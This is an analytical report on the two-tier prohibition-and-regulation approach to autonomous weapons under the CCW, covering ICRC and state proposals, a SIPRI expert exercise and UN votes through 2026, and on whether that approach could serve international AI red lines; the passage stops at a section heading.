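# Can the Two-Tier Strategy on Autonomous Weapons Work for International AI Red Lines?

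## Background: two campaigns and what would be transferred

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Many came to favour a two-tier approach, a treaty design that prohibits some systems (the prohibition tier) and places conditions on all others (the regulated tier). In November 2026 the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

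In 2025, a separate campaign began urging governments to agree on AI red lines, meaning limits on AI behaviour and use that apply in all circumstances. The weapons campaign started a decade earlier, so anyone drafting AI red lines will be tempted to borrow from it. Whether they should depends on the purpose of each part of the weapons strategy.

### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

The landmine is the oldest version of the idea behind autonomous weapons. Once a soldier has armed and buried it, the fuse reacts to whatever comes close, and no person looks at the target or picks the moment. Most people who argue about autonomous weapons have newer machines in mind, such as an armed drone that circles over an area, compares its camera images with a stored target profile, and dives on a match. But the two work in much the same way. The person who activates either weapon knows roughly where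 it will strike and at what kind of object, but not which object or when. The drone adds range and a far wider choice of targets. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a treaty, wanted it to cover every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs, and a mine's pressure plate is a crude sensor. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

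International humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, already applies to all of these weapons. Three of its rules run through the whole debate:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may aim only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: attackers may not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
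- Precaution: attackers must do everything feasible to spare civilians, for example by giving a warning or choosing another weapon.

A mine cannot follow any of these rules, so the people who lay it have to follow them in advance. The detailed rules are in a 1996 protocol on mines, reprinted in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law. Armies may not use anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. They may use other hand-laid anti-personnel mines if the mines destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, or if soldiers fence, mark and watch the area and clear it before they leave. This is already a small two-tier scheme, which forbids one kind of mine and sets conditions on the rest.

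Judging in advance whether an attack will be lawful gets harder as the weapon's reach and running time grow. Proportionality is the hardest to judge because it depends on circumstances that change. A road that carries only army trucks at noon may carry a school bus at four. Many states have therefore asked for meaningful human control over any use of force, meaning enough human judgement and ability to intervene, but they have not agreed on how much is enough.

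### The CCW and its consensus rule

Those mine rules belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which the talks on autonomous weapons also took place. Governments adopted it in 1980, and it has been in force since December 1983. The UN Treaty Collection lists 128 parties to the treaty under its full name, the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*.

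The CCW is a framework whose main text forbids no particular weapon. The prohibitions are in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five so far, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and need not accept the others. The United States joined in 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009. The convention and its protocols apply in armed conflict, including civil war, but not to riots or other unrest short of it.

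Under the CCW's formal rules, adding a protocol looks easy. Any party may propose one. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen do, the UN Secretary-General calls a conference open to all states, including those outside the CCW. Review conferences, held about every five years, can also consider new protocols. An adopted protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. At the 1995 review conference, the parties banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before anyone had used them in war. This is the standard example of a preventive ban, a prohibition that comes before the weapon is in wide use.

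That procedure does not obviously let one state block the rest, but new protocols must be adopted in the same manner as the convention itself, which delegates adopted without a vote in 1980. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert 2021) explains that they could not agree on how to vote. This set a precedent, and the CCW has worked by consensus ever since. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that a procedure resulting from a non-decision does not bind later conferences and that the parties are free to choose another, but they have kept it.

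Consensus here means that no state formally objects, for instance by asking for a vote. This is weaker than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state may join a consensus while keeping its reservations about the text and putting them on record. But the rule also means that a single government can block a decision, on procedure as well as substance. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the role of observers such as campaign groups. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the meeting went ahead in "informal mode".

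Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions could not get consensus in the CCW either, so they concluded treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008. There is still a serious case for consensus, because disarmament directly affects national security and many states regard a decision that everyone has accepted as more credible and more likely to be carried out. Rosert, who wants majority voting, concedes that states are more likely to comply with rules they have all agreed to.

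Within the CCW, autonomous weapons are handled by a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 and is open to all member states. Its most recent mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the British campaign group Article 36 noted in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025). The group could discuss what rules might contain but had no authority to negotiate them, and nobody had to say whether they would be binding.

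### AI red lines and the Global Call

The second campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". A red line on use restricts what people may do with an AI system, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A red line on behaviour restricts what the system itself does or is able to do, such as self-replication, where it copies itself to other computers and runs there without human authorisation. The organisers give examples of both kinds but endorse none, since they think scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. The examples include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, so the two campaigns overlap.

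The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it that morning at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates and several senior staff of AI companies, according to the Global Call's launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The number of individual signatories later passed 300.

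The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure that these were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' more detailed plan is much more modest. Its goal for the same date is either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement in which willing states launch negotiations on a treaty. The eventual treaty would have a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent oversight body.

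Some legal scholars, including Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, share the diagnosis. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Chesterman argues that international rules on AI are overwhelmingly non-binding and that they lack, above all, red lines, in particular for AI that people could neither control nor contain. He also notes that any drafter will have difficulty specifying the harm that a ban is supposed to prevent, and that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) looks like and when it comes out. The role of companies is perhaps the biggest difference between the two campaigns, because the CCW's rules govern fighting forces in wartime, while many AI red lines would have to govern companies in peacetime.

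### Treaties, protocols, resolutions and declarations

Diplomats call any agreed text an "instrument", whether or not it is binding, and much of the arguing in Geneva has been over which kind to aim for.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, normally by signing and then ratifying. Signing alone does not make a state a party. Egypt signed the CCW on 10 April 1981, the day it opened for signature, and has still not ratified it. A protocol is a treaty attached to a parent treaty, and it is just as binding on the states that accept it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts how, in November 2026, the parties to the CCW began with a proposal to negotiate a protocol and agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument. That change, which looks like an edit to an outsider, removed any commitment to a binding result.

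A General Assembly resolution is easier to get, because the Assembly can vote. By Ebo and Prizeman's count, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session. Resolutions on such matters are recommendations and create no legal duty, but they can lead to treaty negotiations. The conference that wrote the CCW met because the Assembly had called for it in resolutions of 1977 and 1978.

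In a political declaration, states make a public commitment without any legal obligation, and a state that breaks its word risks little more than embarrassment. Declarations can also let states appear to have acted. In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, and France and Germany then presented the same principles elsewhere as a political declaration. Article 36 objected in its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that this let the two governments say they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the content had not changed. Political commitments on AI already exist. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

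### The parts of the strategy, and what counts as a transfer

No single document sets out the weapons strategy. Governments and campaigners developed it over years and disagreed about some of it. Human Rights Watch (2022), for example, had given up on the CCW and urged states to start a separate process with majority voting and a clear deadline. Still, six parts recur often enough to examine one by one.

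| Part | Its job in the weapons strategy | The same job for AI red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rest the prohibitions on humanitarian law that states already accept | Rest each prohibition on some law that states already accept |
| Regulated tier | Win over states that want to keep most autonomous weapons | Win over states that want to keep developing most AI |
| Forum | Keep the major military powers in the talks, since nobody can outvote them | Keep the states with the leading AI companies in the talks |
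| Treatment of national security | Bind armed forces directly | Reach military and intelligence uses of AI as well as commercial ones |
| Timing | Prohibit the weapon before armies depend on it | Prohibit the system or behaviour before companies and governments depend on it |
| Deadlines | Force a decision: in October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026 | Force a decision by the end of 2026, or by some later date |

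A part transfers successfully if it serves the same purpose for AI that it was meant to serve for weapons. The test uses the intended purpose because the weapons campaign has not won its treaty, so a test of past success would reject every part, including sound ones that failed for other reasons. The test also requires more than resemblance. Negotiators could copy the CCW's consensus rule into an AI forum word for word, but if the United States or China still stayed away, the rule would not secure their participation, the one benefit that justified its drawbacks.

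The table omits verification because the weapons strategy offers little on it that could be transferred. When China signed the CCW in 1981, it complained that the convention had no means of supervising compliance or verifying violations, and France and Italy regretted the failure of a West German proposal for a committee of experts to check alleged violations. The organisers of the Global Call want independent verification and look to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

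## How the two-tier proposal for autonomous weapons works

Whether a regulated tier can win over states that want to keep most autonomous weapons depends on which weapons go in which tier. States agree on this much less than their shared use of the term "two-tier" suggests, and they have not settled how to divide the tiers. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024), written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes four versions. The first puts bans and limits in one tier and duties to act in the other. The second has one tier for developing the weapons and one for using them. The third bans "fully" autonomous weapons and regulates "partially" autonomous ones. The fourth, which Bruun uses, bans some weapons outright and sets conditions on all others. The ICRC's proposal has the same structure.

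The campaign began with a simpler proposal, a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons" altogether, which Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School called for in 2012 (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A total ban fits badly with the wide definition that negotiators have since moved towards. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts, provisionally covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which includes ship defences that navies rely on every day. The definition also excludes some systems. On the ICRC's understanding, a weapon that steers itself towards a target that a person has picked is not autonomous, and neither is software that only advises a commander.

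### Four tests for the prohibition tier

The least controversial test bans weapons that nobody could use in line with humanitarian law. Bruun found it in most national papers, from Pakistan's to that of the United States and its partners. States usually describe these as weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that operators cannot aim at a specific military objective. The bar is high because the law treats unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks separately. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it cannot comply with the law in its normal or expected circumstances of use. For example, a munition might recognise tanks reliably in open desert but confuse them with lorries in a town. Firing it into the town would be unlawful, but the test would not ban the munition itself. The test therefore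 probably bans very few weapons that any army would want to build.

The ICRC (2021) proposed a stricter test, asking states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It reasoned that if the person launching a weapon cannot anticipate what will set off a strike, they cannot aim it at a particular target or limit the damage. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because nobody can explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person.

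Many governments accept some form of this. The United States, Japan, Austria and Palestine all hold that the law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody could reasonably anticipate. They disagree about machine learning, in which software derives its own rules for recognising a target from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. The ICRC now lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms, as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. On a strict reading, that would ban much of what armies are developing, and several governments that accept the general test reject applying it this way.

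Another proposed test would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC, Austria, Palestine and the main campaign groups support it. The legal argument is that a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a soldier becomes a protected person on surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, which can happen within seconds. The law also has no agreed signal for surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it. The ICRC also argues on ethical grounds that a machine process should not decide who lives or dies, and this argument seems to carry at least as much weight as the legal one. The ban would cover only weapons that target people directly, so an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank with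 its crew inside would remain legal.

Defenders of such weapons answer that the law places the duty on the commander, not on the machine. They say a commander could choose a time and place where only enemy fighters are present, and keep the attack short. The ICRC replies that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which this would work without a significant risk of breaking the law.

Campaigners add a test of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) sets out the treaty that the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants. The treaty would create a general duty to keep such control over the use of force. It would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and weapons that pick out people from data such as weight, heat or sound. It would also impose positive duties to keep people in control of all other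 systems. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch partly defines meaningful human control in Just Security (2023): users must be able to understand and predict the system, and its operation must be limited in time and area.

In practice, the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control overlaps heavily with the ICRC's predictability test. Human Rights Watch's example of a weapon without such control is a complex system whose learning algorithms produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects. The two approaches differ more in scope, because the campaigners' general duty applies to the use of force with any device and would bind police as well as armies.

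A ban based on human control can also be very narrow. In Finland and others' *Working paper* (2022), seven European states proposed to outlaw only lethal systems operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Read literally, this would ban almost nothing, since a commander who chooses when and where to launch a weapon has some control over it.

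### What the regulated tier would limit

A commander has to judge in advance every strike that an autonomous weapon might make, which is why the ICRC treats the attack as beginning at activation. All the proposed limits make this judgment easier by reducing the number of things that could happen between activation and impact.

- **Target types.** The ICRC would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, warships, tanks and military radars. It would exclude things that become targets only through their use, such as a civilian pick-up truck while it carries soldiers to the front.
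- **Duration, area and scale.** A treaty would cap how long a weapon may search, how far it may range, and how many strikes it may carry out. The ICRC proposes no figures.
- **Situations.** Armies could use autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, for instance on the high seas far from shipping lanes, or inside a fenced military area.
- **Human supervision.** A person must be able to follow what the weapon is doing, step in, and switch it off in time. In its 2026 paper the ICRC asks for this "to the maximum extent feasible", and where it is not feasible the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

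The ICRC says these limits follow existing practice. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects, away from civilians and under live supervision, and many of the weapons do not move. If this is right, the regulated tier would require little change from armed forces at present. It would mainly affect newer weapons that search wider areas for longer, against more kinds of target.

Some states still dispute the details. The United States has argued that keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". For example, an accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead might endanger fewer people than the alternative when defending a populated area. This is a good objection, because people most want an automatic defence when their town is under rocket fire, and the ICRC's limit on situations would on its face forbid it there.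 The United States and Britain also deny that the law requires constant supervision, and ask only that commanders exercise judgement that fits the circumstances.

The ICRC generally replies to claims that machines may do better by saying that people often make the wrong comparison. In its view, the right comparison is between a person who chooses a weapon's target and a person who uses a weapon without choosing its targets, and the second person always knows less.

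By 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts had agreed that states should limit target types "when necessary", which lets each state decide when limits are necessary. When the ICRC later commented on the Group's draft report, it still asked for a ban on targeting people and for other targets to be restricted to objects that are military objectives by nature.

### The narrow versions: China and the United States

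China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sorts weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, which resembles the ICRC's design, but it defines "unacceptable" differently. It lists five characteristics: the weapon carries a lethal payload; it operates without human intervention or control throughout its mission; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expect.

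The natural reading of China's proposal is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. An engineer could take a weapon out of the banned class by adding an off switch or freezing its software before launch. It is hard to see why any military would want a weapon with all five, so a ban would not require states to give up anything useful. China's "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. Some weapons therefore belong to neither class, such as a munition that flies beyond radio contact but discriminates between targets and does not learn.

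The United States and its partners also proposed a small prohibition, but they defined it differently. The *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) of Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States propose prohibitions "on the basis of" humanitarian law. According to Bruun, they cover weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the law, and weapons whose effects users could not reasonably anticipate or control. Either ground is enough to prohibit a weapon, so the draft is stricter than China's list. But each ground restates a duty that the sponsors already accept, and the articles do not ban targeting people or machine learning. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), the sponsors submitted draft articles under the same title in 2025, joined by Czechia, Estonia, Latvia,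 Lithuania and Poland.

### Sorting three weapons

Three weapons show how much these versions differ. The first is a warship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The second is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it detects a military radar's signal and then dives at the radar. Militaries already have both. The third is a small armed quadcopter that recognises people by their faces and attacks without human approval. In 2021 the ICRC counted it among possible future weapons.

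| Test | Ship's missile defence | Radar-hunting munition | Drone that identifies people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could use it lawfully | Not banned | Not banned | Disputed |
| Effects not sufficiently understood, predicted and explained | Not banned | Not banned, if its software is simple and fixed | Probably banned, if the software relies on machine learning |
| Designed or used to target people | Not banned | Not banned | Banned |
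| No meaningful human control | Not banned | Not banned, if its time and area are tightly limited | Probably banned |
| China's five characteristics | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned, if anyone can stop it or its software is fixed |
| Draft articles of the US and partners | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned, if a commander can anticipate and control its effects |

The ship's gun is the easy case. It fires at objects that are military by nature, for short periods, while a sailor who can stop it watches. Every proposal puts it in the regulated tier, and it already meets most of the limits there. Only the limit on situations might restrict it, if the ship were sailing close to a busy port.

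The radar-hunting munition also falls in the regulated tier, but in its case the limits would change how armies use it. Military radars are lawful targets by nature, and a sensor that detects a known signal is fairly easy to understand, so much depends on where the radar is. The munition would meet the ICRC's limits against a radar on an empty hilltop if it searched a small area for a short time, but not against one on the roof of an apartment block. If its operators cannot reach it by radio, it would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

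The proposals differ in how they treat the face-recognising drone. The ban on targeting people would prohibit it however good its software is, which is the ban's main attraction. The other tests all require an argument about how reliable the drone is or how much control is enough.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on whether a person chose the specific target, is awkward to apply to a drone sent to kill a particular person. A commander who loads a general's photograph into the drone has arguably chosen the target, though without knowing when or where the drone will strike. If the drone finds the general and waits for an operator to approve the shot, it is not an autonomous weapon, and neither tier applies. The ICRC warns that switching from one mode to the other may take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine. Inspectors would have great trouble detecting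 either change.

### How SIPRI tested the tiers on experts

Governments find it hard to agree on limits in the abstract because the right limits depend so much on the weapon and where it is used. SIPRI tried to avoid this problem by asking people to judge specific cases. On 22 and 23 January 2024, it brought 22 experts to Stockholm, including military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, as well as people from universities, campaign groups and the ICRC. They spoke on the understanding that their remarks would not be attributed.

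The organisers invented two loitering munitions for a war between "State A" and "State B". Alpha-100 targeted tanks and could circle for two hours over 20 square kilometres. It followed hand-written rules and recognised its targets correctly 85% of the time in good conditions. Beta-100 attacked soldiers in trenches and could circle for up to 20 minutes. Both would work mainly where jamming cut them off from their operators. One Alpha variant used machine learning and recognised its targets correctly 95% of the time, and another also attacked pick-up trucks with mounted guns. One Beta variant used facial recognition to find senior officers, and another analysed people's posture and emotions to look for civilians taking part in the fighting.

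The exercise followed the two tiers. Participants first reviewed each weapon as if deciding whether their state could have it at all. Then they received a mission and named the limits they would impose.

They agreed at the extremes. Most accepted Alpha-100 against tanks in an area free of civilians, and everybody rejected the Beta that judged civilians by their posture. In between they split:

- More than half would never allow an autonomous weapon to attack things like the gun-carrying trucks, whose status depends on their use.
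- On attacking soldiers in trenches they divided equally.
- They also divided about evenly on machine learning. Half thought it off-limits even though it had raised the accuracy from 85% to 95%, because users would understand the weapon less well.
- Many called an 85% accuracy rate too low in any setting. Others would accept it if a munition that failed simply hit the ground.
- They agreed that a weapon with an accuracy of 50% or less would probably be indiscriminate in all circumstances.

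"Online learning", in which a weapon keeps changing its own targeting rules after launch, was the technical feature they came closest to banning. Most of them thought it should never be allowed.

Participants tended to judge combinations of features. They would tolerate one source of uncertainty, such as a learned target recogniser, if everything else was predictable, including the type of target and the absence of civilians. Most found cases with more than one source of uncertainty problematic or impermissible. This suggests writing some rules about combinations, as the CCW has done before. Its protocol on incendiary weapons forbids using air-delivered incendiaries against military objectives located among civilians, but doesn't ban the weapons themselves or all attacks near civilians.

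The group also found it easier to agree on the regulated tier than on the prohibition tier. It broadly agreed that users must know how the weapon behaves and fails, have detailed and current knowledge of the area, and work within clearly assigned responsibilities that extend back to the programmers. Bruun concluded that starting from such duties may be more viable for states, and proposed building both tiers around "human agency", meaning the users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does.

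The exercise is limited evidence because its 22 participants were not negotiating for their governments, and most were humanitarian lawyers. It shows little about the ethical case for a ban, since several participants said they would refuse to use Beta-100 for ethical reasons even if it were legal, but did not explain those reasons further. It is better evidence on the legal question, because legal experts considering the same hypothetical drone on the same mountainside could not agree whether the law allowed it.

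### The blinding-laser protocol as a two-tier text

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which many campaigners cite as a model, has both tiers. It prohibits parties from using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, and from transferring them to anyone. For all other military lasers, parties must take feasible precautions against blinding people permanently, including training their forces. The ban does not cover blindness that occurs as a side effect of a legitimate use, such as dazzling the optics on an enemy tank.

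The protocol left nearly all uses of lasers legal. Armies still use them to measure distances and guide bombs, and surgeons use them to operate on eyes. Natalie Nunn, a humanitarian lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that rules on autonomous weapons should take the same form. She would ban systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and strictly regulate the rest.

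The blinding lasers protocol is a weaker model for autonomous weapons than it looks. Engineers can recognise a blinding laser's purpose in its design, whereas autonomy is a function that a software update can add to many existing weapons. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers are the narrower class. A ban can work without a neat category of weapon, since earlier treaties have also banned functions, effects and particular uses, as Bruun points out in a separate essay, but it is harder to draft. The incendiary weapons protocol covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have argued ever since over munitions that burn people but were designed mainly for something else. This is a good reason for the ICRC's wording, "designed or used", which prevents a state from escaping a ban by citing the maker's intent.

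The other weakness is political. Many armies want autonomous weapons, but Bruun observes that the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest.

### Does banning unlawful weapons add anything?

Both supporters and opponents of a treaty object that a prohibition tier covering only weapons nobody could use lawfully would achieve nothing, because those weapons are already illegal. In May 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Docherty called this "a true but rather obvious statement" that the Group could have made before it met.

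The complaint is correct about the bare lawful-use test. An engineer or a commander cannot learn which weapon to give up from a rule that forbids whatever the law forbids. Much of the prohibition tier that the United States and its partners propose has the same weakness, although they do at least commit in writing to requiring that users can anticipate a weapon's effects.

The ICRC gives a better answer for the other tests. States accept the same general rules but draw different limits from them, so a specific ban replaces their separate interpretations with a common one. The SIPRI exercise supports this. If half of a group of specialists thinks the law permits an autonomous attack on soldiers in a trench and half thinks it does not, a treaty forbidding such attacks would change the law as the first half understands it.

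The ICRC adds that states have banned weapons that the general rules still allowed in some cases, because the harm outweighed the military value, as most states did with anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are also easier to monitor and enforce than general principles, and that they stigmatise a weapon even among states that never join the treaty.

A list of banned weapons could imply that every weapon not on it is permitted. The ICRC wants the new rules to add to existing law without displacing any of it, and drafters could write that into the text.

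The remaining difficulty is what states would give up by accepting a ban. A state that believes a ban merely repeats existing law loses nothing by accepting it, which is why the lawful-use test has so many supporters. The bans that would add most, on targeting people and on machine learning that users cannot explain, would take options away from states that read the law more loosely, including several of those most likely to build the weapons.

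## How states received the two-tier proposal, 2021 to 2026

The stricter bans would limit the options of several of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, and any one of those states can block a decision in the CCW. By nearly every count, the number of governments asking for a treaty grew between 2021 and 2026, but the CCW's parties never agreed to negotiate one.

### Mandates and drafts, 2021 to 2025

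The parties had their first real chance to act on the two-tier idea in December 2021, at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any step towards binding rules. The conference told the Group of Governmental Experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). These could range from a new protocol to a list of good practices. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate ambiguous and said it fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

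In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, which was to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group had until the end of 2026. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the speaker who read the mandate aloud called it a "carefully crafted formula". The description fits, because governments that wanted a treaty got the word "instrument", which at least implied a text, while those that did not want one got a clause leaving its nature open and kept a veto over every element.

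The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the draft elements in the rolling text, which he introduced in August 2024 and revised as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will lists further versions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025. States had no obligation to adopt whatever version came last, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out. The text mattered all the same, because it gave governments something specific to support. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them in November, which made 46, the campaign reported in *Will states take the next step in 2026?*

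The CCW was poorly placed to act on this. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reported that the Ugandan diplomat who presided had agreed to do so on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a vote in the UN General Assembly, so its voting record shows how many states will back a step. The Assembly's First Committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the second, in 2024, by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. In 2025 the campaign counted 156 votes in favour. On 29 October 2026 the result was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news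 report that draws on the official documents.

Support hardly changed from 2023 to 2026, but the UN General Assembly's requests became much stronger. In 2023 the Assembly only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. Resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text dropped the word "future" and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as quoted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

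These votes are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they look. An "instrument" need not be binding, and a government gives up nothing by voting for a resolution that it expects others to stop in Geneva. Narrower counts are more informative:

- In September 2026, 76 states supported opening negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).
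- Halfway through the Review Conference in November, the campaign put the number of states supporting a binding instrument at 98, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Both figures come from organisations that want a treaty, but the seventy parties would still be a majority even if those organisations had counted a handful of them too generously.

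Five military powers matter most to any binding rule, and none of them has asked for the treaty that campaigners want:

- **United States.** It voted for the Assembly's first resolution in 2023 and against the one in 2026. It now argues for a non-binding text.
- **Russia.** It has voted against all four resolutions. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first and added that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".
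- **Israel.** It abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2026. Foulkes (2026), in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, names it alongside the United States and Russia as resisting binding controls.
- **China.** It abstained in both years. Hiebert describes its position as strategically ambiguous: it has supported some kind of ban on and off, while its armed forces try to automate nearly every part of warfare.
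- **India.** It voted against the 2023 resolution and has called a binding instrument premature, but it was not among the five opponents in 2026. Those were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

### The expert report of September 2026

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

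The experts kept most of the regulated tier, at least in outline. Under their elements, states should use autonomous weapons only within a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine. States should set suitable limits on an operation's scale, types of target, duration and area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against people trusting machines too readily.

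The prohibition tier fared much worse. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law, and that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions with wide support. Four changes stand out:

| What the experts removed | What the change affects |
|---|---|
| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | The basis for banning weapons whose effects users cannot understand, including many that rely on machine learning |
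| References to design and development | Duties that would apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield |
| International law other than humanitarian law | Human rights law, which governs police and other uses of force outside war |
| The reference to ethical considerations | One of the two main arguments for banning weapons that target people |

Reaching Critical Will reported that at a meeting in January 2026, some participants had already complained that the draft was missing agreed language on predictability, and one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. In August, the ICRC still welcomed the draft elements as a reflection of real convergence among the parties in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). After the cuts, it concluded that the group had failed to agree on the content of the prohibitions and restrictions and had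 mostly restated the general principles of humanitarian law.

Some delegations accepted even this version only with conditions. On the last day, Turkey said it would join the consensus based on a "clear understanding" about the elements, and it put that understanding on record, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

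### Rival proposals for the Review Conference

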